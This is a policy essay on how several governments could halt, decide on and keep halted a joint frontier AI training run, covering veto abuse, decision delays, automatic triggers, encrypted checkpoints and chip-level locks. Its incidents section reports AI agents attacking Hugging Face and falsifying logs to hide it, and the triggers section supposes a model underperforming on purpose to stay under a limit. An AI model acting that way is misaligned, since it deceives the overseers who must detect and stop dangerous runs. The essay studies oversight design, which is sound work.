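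Pro-Iranian militiamen who held French hostages in Lebanon listed repayment of Iran's loan to France among their demands, according to the Los Angeles Times (*France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran*, 1986). The French and Iranian governments denied any connection between the loan and the hostages. Iran's news agency said France paid a first $330 million in November 1986. French newspapers reported that the two countries nearly reached a final agreement in July 1991, but that it failed because Iran asked for enriched uranium at the last moment (Los Angeles Times, *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*).

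The two countries settled at the end of 1991, twelve and a half years after the default. Iran received $1.6 billion in all, including interest, but Eurodif never delivered any fuel, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. France argued that the supply contract had expired in 1990. Iran has since cited the episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that it needs its own enrichment plants.

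Italy used its own veto in the same project, on a smaller scale. Its reactor programme was late and it no longer needed as much uranium, so it wanted a smaller share. Genton reports that it refused to sign a convention on Eurodif's taxes and safeguards until its partners had cut its share from 25 to 16.25 percent.

The Eurodif case suggests that a financier with a 10 percent share has little power if the other partners can carry on without it, while the host can keep both the plant and the money. Genton writes that one advantage of building in France was that it removed the political risk of depending on a foreign site. France's partners had to accept that risk.

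### Hungary and aid to Ukraine

Changes to the European Union's long-term budget need the agreement of all 27 member governments. At a summit in December 2023, Hungary vetoed a change that included €50 billion in aid for Ukraine. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said that Hungary should receive all the EU money frozen over concerns about the rule of law. The European Commission had released about €10 billion of that money the day before the summit, saying that Hungary had reformed its courts.

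The other 26 governments could have raised the aid outside the EU budget, though this would have been slower and more awkward. Hungary gave way on February 1, 2024, about seven weeks after its veto. At the summit it got a yearly debate on the aid and a possible review after two years, but not the yearly veto it wanted. The Commission may have released the €10 billion partly to win Hungary's agreement, though it denied this. The other governments probably conceded less because they could proceed without Hungary.

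### What each remedy does to the power to stop

Spare sites are the most effective remedy against extortion, but they also weaken the power to stop more than any other remedy. In the example, being able to finish elsewhere for an extra 10 reduces the custodian's claim from 40 to 5. If the others can continue without a custodian, though, it can no longer stop the run by withdrawing, even for good reasons.

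A project could keep more of the power to stop a run by giving the replacement site chips but no usable key until reviewers found that a custodian had withdrawn in bad faith. An honest custodian could still stop the run, at least until the review was over. Klein and colleagues treat such standby capacity as a waste caused by opportunism, since nobody would pay for it if there were no risk of opportunism. The waste would be smaller if the spare chips were used for other work while on standby.

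Custodians can keep their formal veto but be required to deposit a bond, which they lose if reviewers find that they abused their power. If reviewers detect half of all abuses, the bond must be more than 80 to deter a custodian from demanding 40. If reviewers also mistake one honest halt in ten for abuse, an honest custodian loses an average of more than 8 each time it stops the run. It will still stop the run to prevent a catastrophe, but might not do so for a moderate danger.

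A bond also needs a neutral holder. Iran's loan worked like a bond already held by its opponent, France, which kept most of it for more than a decade. Klein and colleagues describe a different kind of collateral in the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze. Franchisees had to buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which they rented for a dollar a month. If they lost the contract, the equipment they had bought was worth much less. A custodian could similarly buy chips that run only with the project's licences. It would then lose heavily if its partners expelled it, but they could use that threat to extort money from it.

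How much power arbitration takes from the custodian depends on whether training continues while the arbitrators deliberate. If it continues, the custodian can only complain. If it stays stopped, the custodian can still impose a temporary halt but needs the arbitrators' agreement to extend it. Suppose the partners lose one unit of value for each week of delay. If the arbitrators had to rule within six weeks, the partners would lose six units by refusing to pay, so the custodian could claim only about three. With no deadline, arbitration would hardly limit the claim. A separate French claim against Iran, over cancelled nuclear reactors, ended in an award of $716 million in October 1991 (MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991)), about twelve years after the cancellation.

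An arbitration ruling must also be enough to restart the machines, because a losing custodian that still holds an indispensable key can ignore it. The members could give the arbitrators a reserve key that replaces only the share the custodian withholds. Fewer governments would then be needed to continue the run, and a coalition that controlled the arbitrators could use the reserve key to take it over.

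Members could also confine the veto to safety grounds, but they could then no longer stop a run for other good reasons, such as a partner secretly copying the weights. The restriction might still block very few extortionists, because nearly any demand can be presented as a matter of safety. The NATO statement of July 2023 itself refers to Turkey's "legitimate security concerns".

Limiting what a custodian can receive for lifting its veto may work better. A custodian that stopped the run over a failed safety test could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or a smaller run, but not for money, equity or trade concessions. The custodian would keep almost all of its power to stop the run. But governments can pay one another through unrelated deals and deny the connection, as France and Iran did over the hostages.

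The last remedy is to take away a custodian's equity after an unjustified halt. This is easier than collecting a fine because the project already keeps the share register. In the example, a ninth of the finished model is worth about 11, far too little to deter a claim of 40. Losing that share is about enough to deter a claim of 3 to 5 if reviewers catch half of the abuses, so the remedy could work alongside a locked spare or a short arbitration deadline. It would not deter a government that no longer wanted the product, as was the case with Iran in 1979.

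Forfeiture weakens the power to stop mainly in doubtful cases. A government that fears losing control of the model won't care much about its shares, but one with an ambiguous test result may not call a halt. The penalty also gives the other members a motive to call a halt unjustified, since they would divide the forfeited shares. The project could remove that motive by giving the shares to a body with no vote in the review.

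## How fast several governments can decide to halt a run

A government that discovers a danger in a joint training run has to warn its partners, show them the evidence and wait for their answers. The run continues in the meantime, so a halt can come too late even under a good halting rule.

How quickly the members must decide depends on the danger. If they worry that the model is slowly becoming too capable, a delay of a few days matters little, because one day of a 90-day run adds only about 1 percent of its computation. But if someone is stealing the model, or the model is breaking into other computers, a delay of even a few hours could be too long. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes of weights in 27 minutes.

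### Six steps from danger to halt

The total delay is the sum of six shorter ones:

| Step | What happens | Effect of adding governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices a problem | May shorten it, if each custodian monitors the run |
| Notification | The operator tells the custodians | Small, if it tells them all at once |
| Agreement on the facts | Governments check the evidence and settle what happened | Large, especially between rivals |
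| Decision | Enough custodians choose to halt | Large if nearly all must agree |
| Transmission | The order reaches the sites | Small |
| Physical stop | Engineers end the job, or the keys expire | Large only if every site must stop and some are slow |

Involving more governments can speed up detection. If each of nine custodians has a 20 percent chance of noticing a problem on any given day, and they look independently, the chance that at least one notices on the first day is 87 percent. All nine would need access to the logs, and an operator worried about espionage might refuse it.

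The effect of having several governments on the time to decide depends mostly on the halt quorum, which is the number that must agree to halt. Suppose that each government takes 24 hours on average to decide, that they all deliberate at the same time, and that all of them eventually choose to halt. If a government that hasn't decided yet is always equally likely to do so in the next hour, the expected time until h of n governments have decided is 24 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − h + 1)) hours. With nine governments, the first decision takes 2.7 hours on average, four decisions take 13 hours, and all nine take 68 hours.

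A joint project with a low halt quorum could therefore decide faster than a single government, which takes 24 hours in this example. The share of governments that must agree matters more than the number of governments. If there were 27 governments and any twelve could halt the run, the decision would take about 14 hours, nearly the same as when any four of nine can halt it. Getting all 27 to agree would take about 93 hours.

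The delay is much longer if governments wait for each other. If each starts deliberating only after the previous one finishes, four governments take four days and nine take nine. Small allies might well wait to see what the largest one does.

When custodians halt a run by refusing to renew a key, the run continues until the current key expires. That takes half the renewal period on average, which is three and a half days for weekly keys and half an hour for hourly ones. Hourly keys are more fragile, because a custodian whose connection fails for an hour has in effect refused to renew. An emergency signal could stop the chips before a weekly key expires, but a hostile host could block it.

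### How long earlier emergencies took

No group of governments has yet voted to halt a training run, so the best available evidence comes from other emergencies.

| Decision | Clock starts | Decision made | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO invokes Article 5 | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | September 12, 2001 | About a day |
| Central banks cut interest rates together | Federal Reserve approves its cut, October 7, 2008 | Joint announcement, October 8, 2008 | Less than a day |
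| WHO declares an Ebola emergency | WHO reports the outbreak, March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 days |
| WHO declares a Covid-19 emergency | WHO learns of the cases in Wuhan, December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 days |
| Security Council demands a pandemic ceasefire | UN Secretary-General's appeal, March 23, 2020 | July 1, 2020 | 100 days |

Article 5 of NATO's treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. The alliance's 19 members invoked it on the evening after the September 11, 2001 attacks, on the condition that the attacks were found to have come from abroad. This condition let them decide before agreeing on the facts. American officials then presented their evidence, and NATO's secretary general confirmed on October 2 that the condition had been met. The members agreed on their first eight practical measures 23 days after the attacks, on October 4.

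At 7 a.m. Washington time on October 8, 2008, the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced rate cuts simultaneously. They could act quickly because each bank's committee could change its own rate without asking a parliament, and a reluctant bank could not have stopped the others. The Bank of Japan expressed support without cutting. Measured from September 15, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, however, the joint cut took 23 days.

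The World Health Organization (WHO) can in principle act quickly, because its director-general alone decides whether to declare an emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the committee did not meet until August, more than four months after the first report, a delay that an independent panel later called unjustifiable. The committee met about Covid-19 on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided, so the director-general waited another week to declare an emergency. Neither declaration required governments to act.

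In 2020 the UN Security Council took 100 days to support a global ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, which hardly anyone openly opposed, because the United States and China were arguing over whether the resolution should mention the WHO. The Council had condemned the September 11 attacks within a day, so its rules alone don't explain the delay. In 2001 no permanent member wanted to use the text to make a point against another.

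In both fast decisions, the people involved already had the authority to decide and were used to working together, the basic facts were public, and no government had to hand control of anything to its partners. A decision to halt a run would have fewer of these advantages. The evidence might be an ambiguous test result that only specialists understand, and members would start losing money as soon as the machines stopped. Five selected cases can't establish a typical delay, but if the result were disputed and the project had prepared nothing, the decision seems more likely to take weeks than a day.

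### The AI incidents of 2026

In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, most or all of the known delay came before any government could have voted.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until July 20. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

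OpenAI could stop its own agents without a vote, but it still took nine days from the start of the attack to identify them, and by then the attack had been over for a week. If nine governments had then needed another day to decide on a halt, the delay would have grown only from nine days to ten, so better monitoring would have helped far more than a faster vote.

The delay was longer in the Australian case. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened files on a government portal that, according to VOA, held health data. The Australian government was not told until September 10, 84 days later. The dates don't show when OpenAI noticed the access, so the delay may have come from slow detection, slow notification or both. Either way, Australia couldn't have asked for a halt during those twelve weeks because it didn't know about the access.

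OpenAI has since set a target of raising an internal alert within half an hour, but telling a foreign government is a separate step. A possible model for that step is the International Health Regulations, which give countries 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO if it may be an international emergency. Under a similar rule, an operator would have to warn every custodian within three days of receiving a report. The operator could still delay the warning by not looking for problems, so the custodians would need to do some monitoring themselves.

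### Authority delegated in advance

Governments could decide faster by letting officials act without consulting their ministers. Each government could appoint a duty officer who may withhold its key for up to three days. If an officer takes two hours on average, instead of the 24 a government takes, the first four of nine would decide in a little over an hour, and all nine in less than six.

Requiring two officials to agree, as with key shares, would reduce the risk of error or corruption. Reluctance to order a halt is harder to fix. The WHO's director-general had the authority to declare an Ebola emergency for months before using it. An officer who stops a multibillion-dollar run over a false alarm will be blamed at once, while one who waits can say the evidence was incomplete. Governments could protect officers by promising not to punish them for a halt that met criteria published in advance.

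The members could instead delegate the decision to the joint operator's head of safety. This would probably be faster still, since that person sees the monitoring data first. But if the head of safety lives in the operator's host country, the government there could pressure them to keep the run going.

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger stops the run without anyone having to decide. It could be set off when a score on a test of hacking skills or the amount of computation used crosses a set limit, or when there is an unauthorised connection to the internet.

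Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A daily test that wrongly fails a safe run 1 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of stopping it at least once in 90 days. Requiring two failures in a row would cut this to less than 1 percent if the errors were independent, but would delay the halt by a day. Avoiding false alarms is worth that delay when testing for capabilities, but not when responding to a break-in.

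People also change their behaviour when they know where the limit is. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that suspended share trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if they fell 7 percent. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the authorities then dropped it. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before trading was halted. A developer approaching a capability limit might tune the model to score just below it, or move the most sensitive work to another run. A capable model might even underperform on purpose.

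Triggers based on security events seem more reliable than those based on capability. Experts can disagree for a long time about what a test score means, but a connection to a forbidden address either happened or didn't. Capability triggers may be more useful for starting a discussion. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed a call in September 2026 for a possible UN institution that would bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds, which the call doesn't define. Crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a halt.

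### Stopping first and voting afterwards

Under the standing stop described earlier, a few custodians can halt the run and the others can overturn their decision. The members therefore argue about the facts while the machines are idle.

Stopping first wastes money whenever the alarm is false. At the rate of depreciation assumed earlier, leaving $10 billion worth of chips idle costs about $8 million a day. If only one alarm in fifty is real, then for each day a dangerous run is stopped, safe runs are stopped for 49 days, at a cost of about $400 million. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous run would do more than $400 million of expected harm in a day. The harm could easily be that large if an agent is breaking into hospitals or someone is stealing the weights, but probably not if the alarm is a slightly worrying test score.

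A temporary stop could also become permanent, because members who want the run to end can dispute the evidence, ask for more tests or boycott the vote. A time limit that only a larger vote can extend prevents this, but it has to leave enough time for a real decision. If governments take 24 hours on average to decide, a three-day stop is almost certainly long enough for four of nine to confirm it, but all nine would decide in time in only 63 percent of cases.

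These methods work best in combination. An unauthorised connection could automatically stop the run for six hours, which is normally long enough for four duty officers to look at the evidence and decide whether to extend the stop to three days. The governments would use that time to decide whether it should last longer. A false alarm that the officers recognise would delay the run by six hours instead of several days.

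### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far worked mainly on notification. The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to talks in California in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). American officials went to Switzerland the following year hoping to discuss runaway AI, but their Chinese counterparts treated the danger as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

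That distrust would make agreement on the facts very slow in an emergency, because the government with the evidence would have to convince another that suspects its motives. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the 2024 channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

Interest returned in the spring of 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both official texts. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a separate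 dialogue on risks and benefits.

The White House gave no starting date for the US-China communication channel for AI incidents, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information the two governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.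 The Australian case would clearly meet the threshold Triolo described, but it might not meet Chan's.

On November 10 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards, Bessent publicised a result on a different subject, an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

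A working channel could shorten notification from weeks to hours, but neither government has promised to stop anything after receiving a warning. VOA reports that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

### The Paris text and the British proposal

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty participants to discuss AI security, and the meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised early warning and better reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers of advanced models also promised to set up ways to interrupt the models' operation, according to the French presidency's communiqué as reported in ABC Color's *Macron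 reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

This is the closest any of the 2026 texts comes to providing for a halt, but it leaves the developer in control of the shutdown. A company could keep the promise with a shutdown procedure that only its own staff may use. The promise also may not cover training, since interrupting a model's operation may only mean cutting off customers' access.

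The declaration's first signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as a supporter, apparently by mistake. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, but that her government then held off joining while it considered its response.

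The declaration is not binding, and the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow up. It could still help if the companies that signed notify affected governments promptly. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models in a country that didn't sign, so the governments that did can't order those runs to stop.

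Britain wants a broader agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The wording does not specify whether the developer, its own government or several governments together would step in.

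## Keeping one party from restarting a halted run

After the members halt a joint run, any of them could gain a great deal by finishing it alone. The model is partly trained, the partners' chips are idle, and a member that resumed in secret would have the only finished copy. To resume the run, it would need a usable checkpoint, enough chips, the training code and data, and people who can run the job.

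### What a restart takes

The code and data are hard to withhold because the sites use them every day and one copy is enough to restart the run. Chips and people, however, can't be copied. A country that supplied the project's engineers could restart within days, but one that supplied only a building and guards might need months to learn how to keep thousands of chips working together. Either would need a readable checkpoint, but not a complete one, because engineers can rebuild the rest of the training state from the weights alone with some extra training.

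Suppose the members halt a planned 100-day run on day 70, and one member holds half of the computing power. The remaining work would take 30 days at full speed, so this member can finish from the last checkpoint in 60 days. Without a checkpoint it has to start over, which takes 200 days at half speed. These figures assume that speed is proportional to the number of chips, that the member has everything else it needs, and that it loses no time adapting the software to a smaller cluster. If preparations took a month, the figures would be 90 and 230 days.

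The checkpoint would save this member 140 days. It would save only 20 if the members had halted the run on day 10, so locking up checkpoints matters most when a halt comes late.

Better algorithms reduce both figures. If they halved the required computation each year (an assumed rate), a restart one year after the halt would take 30 days with the checkpoint and 100 without it. After about 21 months, starting from nothing would take 60 days, the same time that resuming would have taken right after the halt. The time for a fresh start may fall even faster, because improvements that change the model's structure are hard to apply to a half-trained model. Locking up the checkpoint therefore delays a restart, but a halt meant to last for years also needs control over the chips.

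### Locking up or deleting the checkpoint

The project can encrypt every checkpoint as the software saves it, and divide the key so that six of the nine members must cooperate to read the files. A member that copied the stored files on its own couldn't use them. But encryption doesn't help if that member made a readable copy on day 69, or if the weights are still in its chips' memory when the run stops. Cutting the power clears the memory within minutes, so inspectors should check that every site cuts it promptly.

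After a halt, the members can also replace their key shares with new ones that can't be combined with the old ones. A member that had used theft or bribery to get five of the six shares it needed would then have to start again.

Replacing the shares has two weaknesses. Old shares still work with each other, so at least four of the nine members must destroy theirs, leaving at most five, too few to rebuild the key. And if someone has already rebuilt the key, new shares of the same key won't stop that person from using it. The members would have to encrypt the checkpoint again under a new key and delete every copy encrypted under the old one.

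Deletion is easy but very hard to verify. Inspectors can watch a machine shred a drive, but they can't see that no other copy exists, and a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Destroying the encryption key instead of the files partly solves this. If four of nine members destroy their shares of a six-of-nine key, nobody can read any encrypted copy again, wherever it is. However, any four members could also use this to permanently wipe out 70 days of everybody's work.

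Another possible answer is special hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed security processor that could prove a chip did not do something by accounting for all the computation it has done. The paper, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 ways of controlling AI chips. In principle, the processor might show that the chips never released readable weights, but only for chips that had it throughout the run.

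Deletion can also destroy evidence. Ansari describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) during training and a verifier replays parts of the run to check that they match. Experts investigating why a test failed would also want to examine the model. A locked checkpoint seems better than a deleted one unless the members are sure they will never resume the run, or consider the model too dangerous to keep.

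### Chips that need several signatures

If a member has a readable checkpoint, its partners can still try to deny it working chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides a chip licensing system into three parts: the licence, a meter that counts use (for example in clock cycles or energy), and an action that slows the chip when the licence runs out. Intel's On Demand service already does something similar for commercial reasons, requiring customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips.

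A scheme called offline licensing, which Ansari takes from a report by the research organisation RAND, would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance once its licence expired. The member with half the computing power would then need 6,000 days, more than 16 years, to finish the last 30 days of work.

A more thorough design by James Petrie, a co-author of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would scatter thousands of tiny locks across each chip. Each lock would control a piece of essential circuitry and stop it when the permitted use runs out. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per lock leaves little room for defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

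Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees instead put the protection in one place, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a separate processor that enforces the rules. If someone breaks in, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how several states could share control of such chips. In the basic version, every approving state must sign each new set of rules. The rules expire after perhaps three months, and the chips lock if no new rules replace the old ones. A majority can extend the existing rules, so one state can't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

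A permission that lasts three months would be too long to keep a run halted. If the last one arrived just before the halt, the member in the example could finish its 60 days of work with a month to spare. Permission for a particular run would have to expire much sooner, perhaps weekly, even if the general rules lasted longer.

A member could also restart a halted run by extending the old rules that allowed it. If all the members sign a new rule forbidding the run, but a single signature is enough to extend the old rules, one member could secretly sign an extension and keep the old rules in force in some of its data centers. Requiring a majority to sign extensions prevents this unless the member has allies. The partners could also have every chip report which rules it is running, but a government could claim that chips it had moved to a secret site were lost in transit. *International Security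 Applications* suggests signing devices that number each approval and will not issue two that conflict, though it leaves the details to further research.

The locks could even help a member that learned to break them. It could resume the run on its own chips and refuse to sign licences for its partners, whose chips would lock. A majority extension would keep the partners' chips working, but under the old restrictions, which the cheating member no longer obeys. *International Security Applications* therefore judges that agreements that only verify compliance are probably more stable than those that lock the chips, since the other side can respond as soon as it detects a violation. A joint project could keep the locks but reduce this danger by letting the remaining members release their own chips once inspectors confirmed that a member had escaped the restrictions. That would restart the race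 but deny the cheater a long head start.

To let people keep using finished models while the chips are locked, the chips could have a permanent fallback that allows small computations and approved models but not research on new models. *International Security Applications* describes this as very hard to build into early versions.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's ratings, published in April 2026, suggest that the measures best suited to preventing a restart are the least developed:

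| Measure | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centers | Deployable now | They take a lot of labour and can't monitor continuously |
| Locating chips by timing their replies to trusted servers | Near-term | Versions that strongly resist tampering still need research |
| Chips that slow down or stop without a licence | Requires R&D | No tamper-resistant version exists |
| Sealed computing for a whole training run | Requires R&D | Current versions don't cover many chips working together |
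| Runs that need several parties' signatures to start | Speculative | No prototype, and no settled rule for a party that doesn't answer |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work had started when he published, the controls would have become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update alone could bring a weaker control, offline licensing, to chips with common security features within a year. The licensing would not be fully secure, but it could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive.

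Older chips would remain a gap in this protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will keep running for years with few or no guarantees, because the full mechanism has to be built into new chips. If the member in the example had unlicensed old chips equal to a tenth of the project's computing power, it could finish the run from the checkpoint in 300 days. That is slow enough for its partners to notice, but much faster than 16 years.

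The members of a joint project are states, which are the most capable attackers in Ansari's analysis. A state laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is impractical. The larger risks are a flaw planted during manufacture and a software flaw that unlocks every chip at once. Ansari does not expect governance hardware to withstand a state indefinitely, and wants it to leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find. The locks therefore depend on inspectors being allowed in.

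### The North Korean freeze

North Korea's nuclear programme is the best-documented case of a state restarting something that inspectors had sealed. By 1994 the country had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for making its fuel, and a reprocessing plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. It was also building two much larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found signs of undeclared plutonium, and North Korea had refused them access to two sites. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that the inspectors could no longer establish the fuel's history.

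Under the *Agreed Framework* of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States to freeze all five facilities within a month and let the IAEA monitor them. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern power reactors, and North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready. North Korea had to dismantle its own plants only when the new reactors were complete, so until then it could restart them if the United States defaulted.

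It also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in a pool beside the reactor. American and North Korean technicians packed them into 400 steel canisters, finishing only in June 2000. IAEA seals and cameras covered the pool, and two inspectors lived at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002).

The arrangement broke down in the autumn of 2002. The United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. (North Korea later denied having such a programme.) IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records what followed almost day by day:

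- On December 12, North Korea wrote that it would lift the freeze, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras.
- On December 21, it cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day it cut all of those at the fuel pool.
- On December 23 and 24, it did the same at the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant.
- On December 27, it told the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to depart on December 31.

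The inspectors saw much of this happen. Yousry Abushady, who led the agency's work in North Korea, recalled that officials covered the cameras and "pointed them to the wall" (IAEA).

The reactor was running again in February 2003. Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory, visited the following January and found the fuel pool empty. He told the United States Senate that his hosts claimed to have reprocessed all the rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003 (Hecker, 2004, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*). He couldn't confirm this, but he saw a working plant with competent staff. He cited an estimate that the rods contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, which the reactor would take four or five years to produce at about 6 kilograms a year. Like the checkpoint in the training example, the rods let North Korea continue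 from where it had stopped.

The seals and cameras still let the agency verify for eight years that the frozen plants were not making plutonium, and it learned of the breach within hours. North Korea couldn't secretly remove a few rods and leave the rest of the agreement in place.

The freeze also did lasting damage to the two larger reactors. Hecker's hosts told him the smaller one had been within a year of completion in 1994. He found its concrete cracked and its steel badly corroded, and by 2008 he thought neither reactor could be saved. Idle chips would also lose value during a long halt.

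Anyone could cut the seals, and North Korea never gave inspectors the access they needed to check whether it had declared all its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* acknowledges that the agency "never had the complete picture" of North Korea's nuclear activities. Once the inspectors left, the agency could not verify that the material they had been monitoring was still there.

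The warning did not lead to a quick response either. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on February 12, 2003. The Council discussed it on April 9 and expressed "concern". According to the dates North Korea gave, the reprocessing was about half finished by then. In the training example, a member with the checkpoint would finish its model a month before a response that took 90 days to arrive.

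Seals on a data center's chips and power equipment would work much as they did on the reactor, but inspectors would learn less from seals on stored checkpoints. This is because checkpoints can be copied, unlike fuel rods, which inspectors can count. A sealed drive shows only that the copy on it has stayed where it is. However, members can encrypt a checkpoint and keep the key shares abroad, a protection that was not possible for plutonium.

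### Taking parts away

North Korea shut the complex down again in July 2007, and the IAEA put back its seals. This time the agreement also required North Korea to disable the plants so that they could not restart quickly. Hecker visited in February 2008 and reported that, by North Korea's own count, it had completed 10 of the 12 agreed steps (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program*, 2008). He estimated that restarting plutonium production would take 6 to 18 months, depending on how far the disabling went. In 2003 the reactor had restarted within two months of the inspectors' departure.

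North Korea deliberately slowed the last two steps, complaining that only 200,000 tons of a promised million tons of fuel oil or its equivalent had arrived. The Senate staff found that deliveries were late. In September 2008 North Korea had the agency remove its seals from the reprocessing plant, and in April 2009 the inspectors left again. North Korea could still restart the disabled plants, though doing so would take longer.

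A training project could remove the network switches that connect the chips inside each building, or the chips' power equipment, and store the parts in another country. If a member needed four months to replace them, its restart would take 180 days instead of 60. This fails if the member has hidden spares or a domestic supplier. But removal needs no new technology, and a host that later expelled the inspectors wouldn't get the parts back. If the members agreed to resume, they could return the parts within days. For a project starting now, removing parts and locking up the checkpoint look more dependable than any chip licence.

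### How many should have to agree to resume

Requiring signatures from at least two members prevents any one member from resuming the run alone, as long as the locks hold. A higher quorum guards against coalitions, but it also lets a smaller group keep the halt in place forever. The table below assumes that a review has found the run safe and that each of the nine members independently votes to resume with probability 0.9. The last column shows what happens if three of them always refuse, perhaps because they have rival projects.

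| Members needed to resume | Smallest group that can prolong the halt | Chance of resuming a safe run | Chance if three always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 6 | 4 | 99% | 53% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | None |
| 8 | 2 | 77% | None |
| 9 | 1 | 39% | None |

Honest members could vote again after more tests, so a single failed vote need not matter much. Members who always refuse are a bigger problem. Three of them leave about an even chance of resuming the run if six votes are required, and can block it if seven are. A quorum of seven may still be necessary if one power can count on five allies, since those six could otherwise restart the run on their own.

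Some people would welcome a permanent veto. *International Security Applications* mentions the view that AI development could endanger all of humanity and should therefore proceed only with the consent of every major party. A permanent halt might be the right result if the model was close to escaping control. But the members would have to accept the veto before the run began, when they knew much less about the danger, and few governments would pay for a project that any one partner could end for good.

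A less drastic approach is to resume in stages. *International Security Applications* describes a ratchet, in which the rules start very strict and can only become more permissive. After a serious incident, the members could forbid all large training runs and then approve particular kinds of work as they learned more. Six members might agree to a week of supervised training followed by new tests, even if they would not agree to finish the run.

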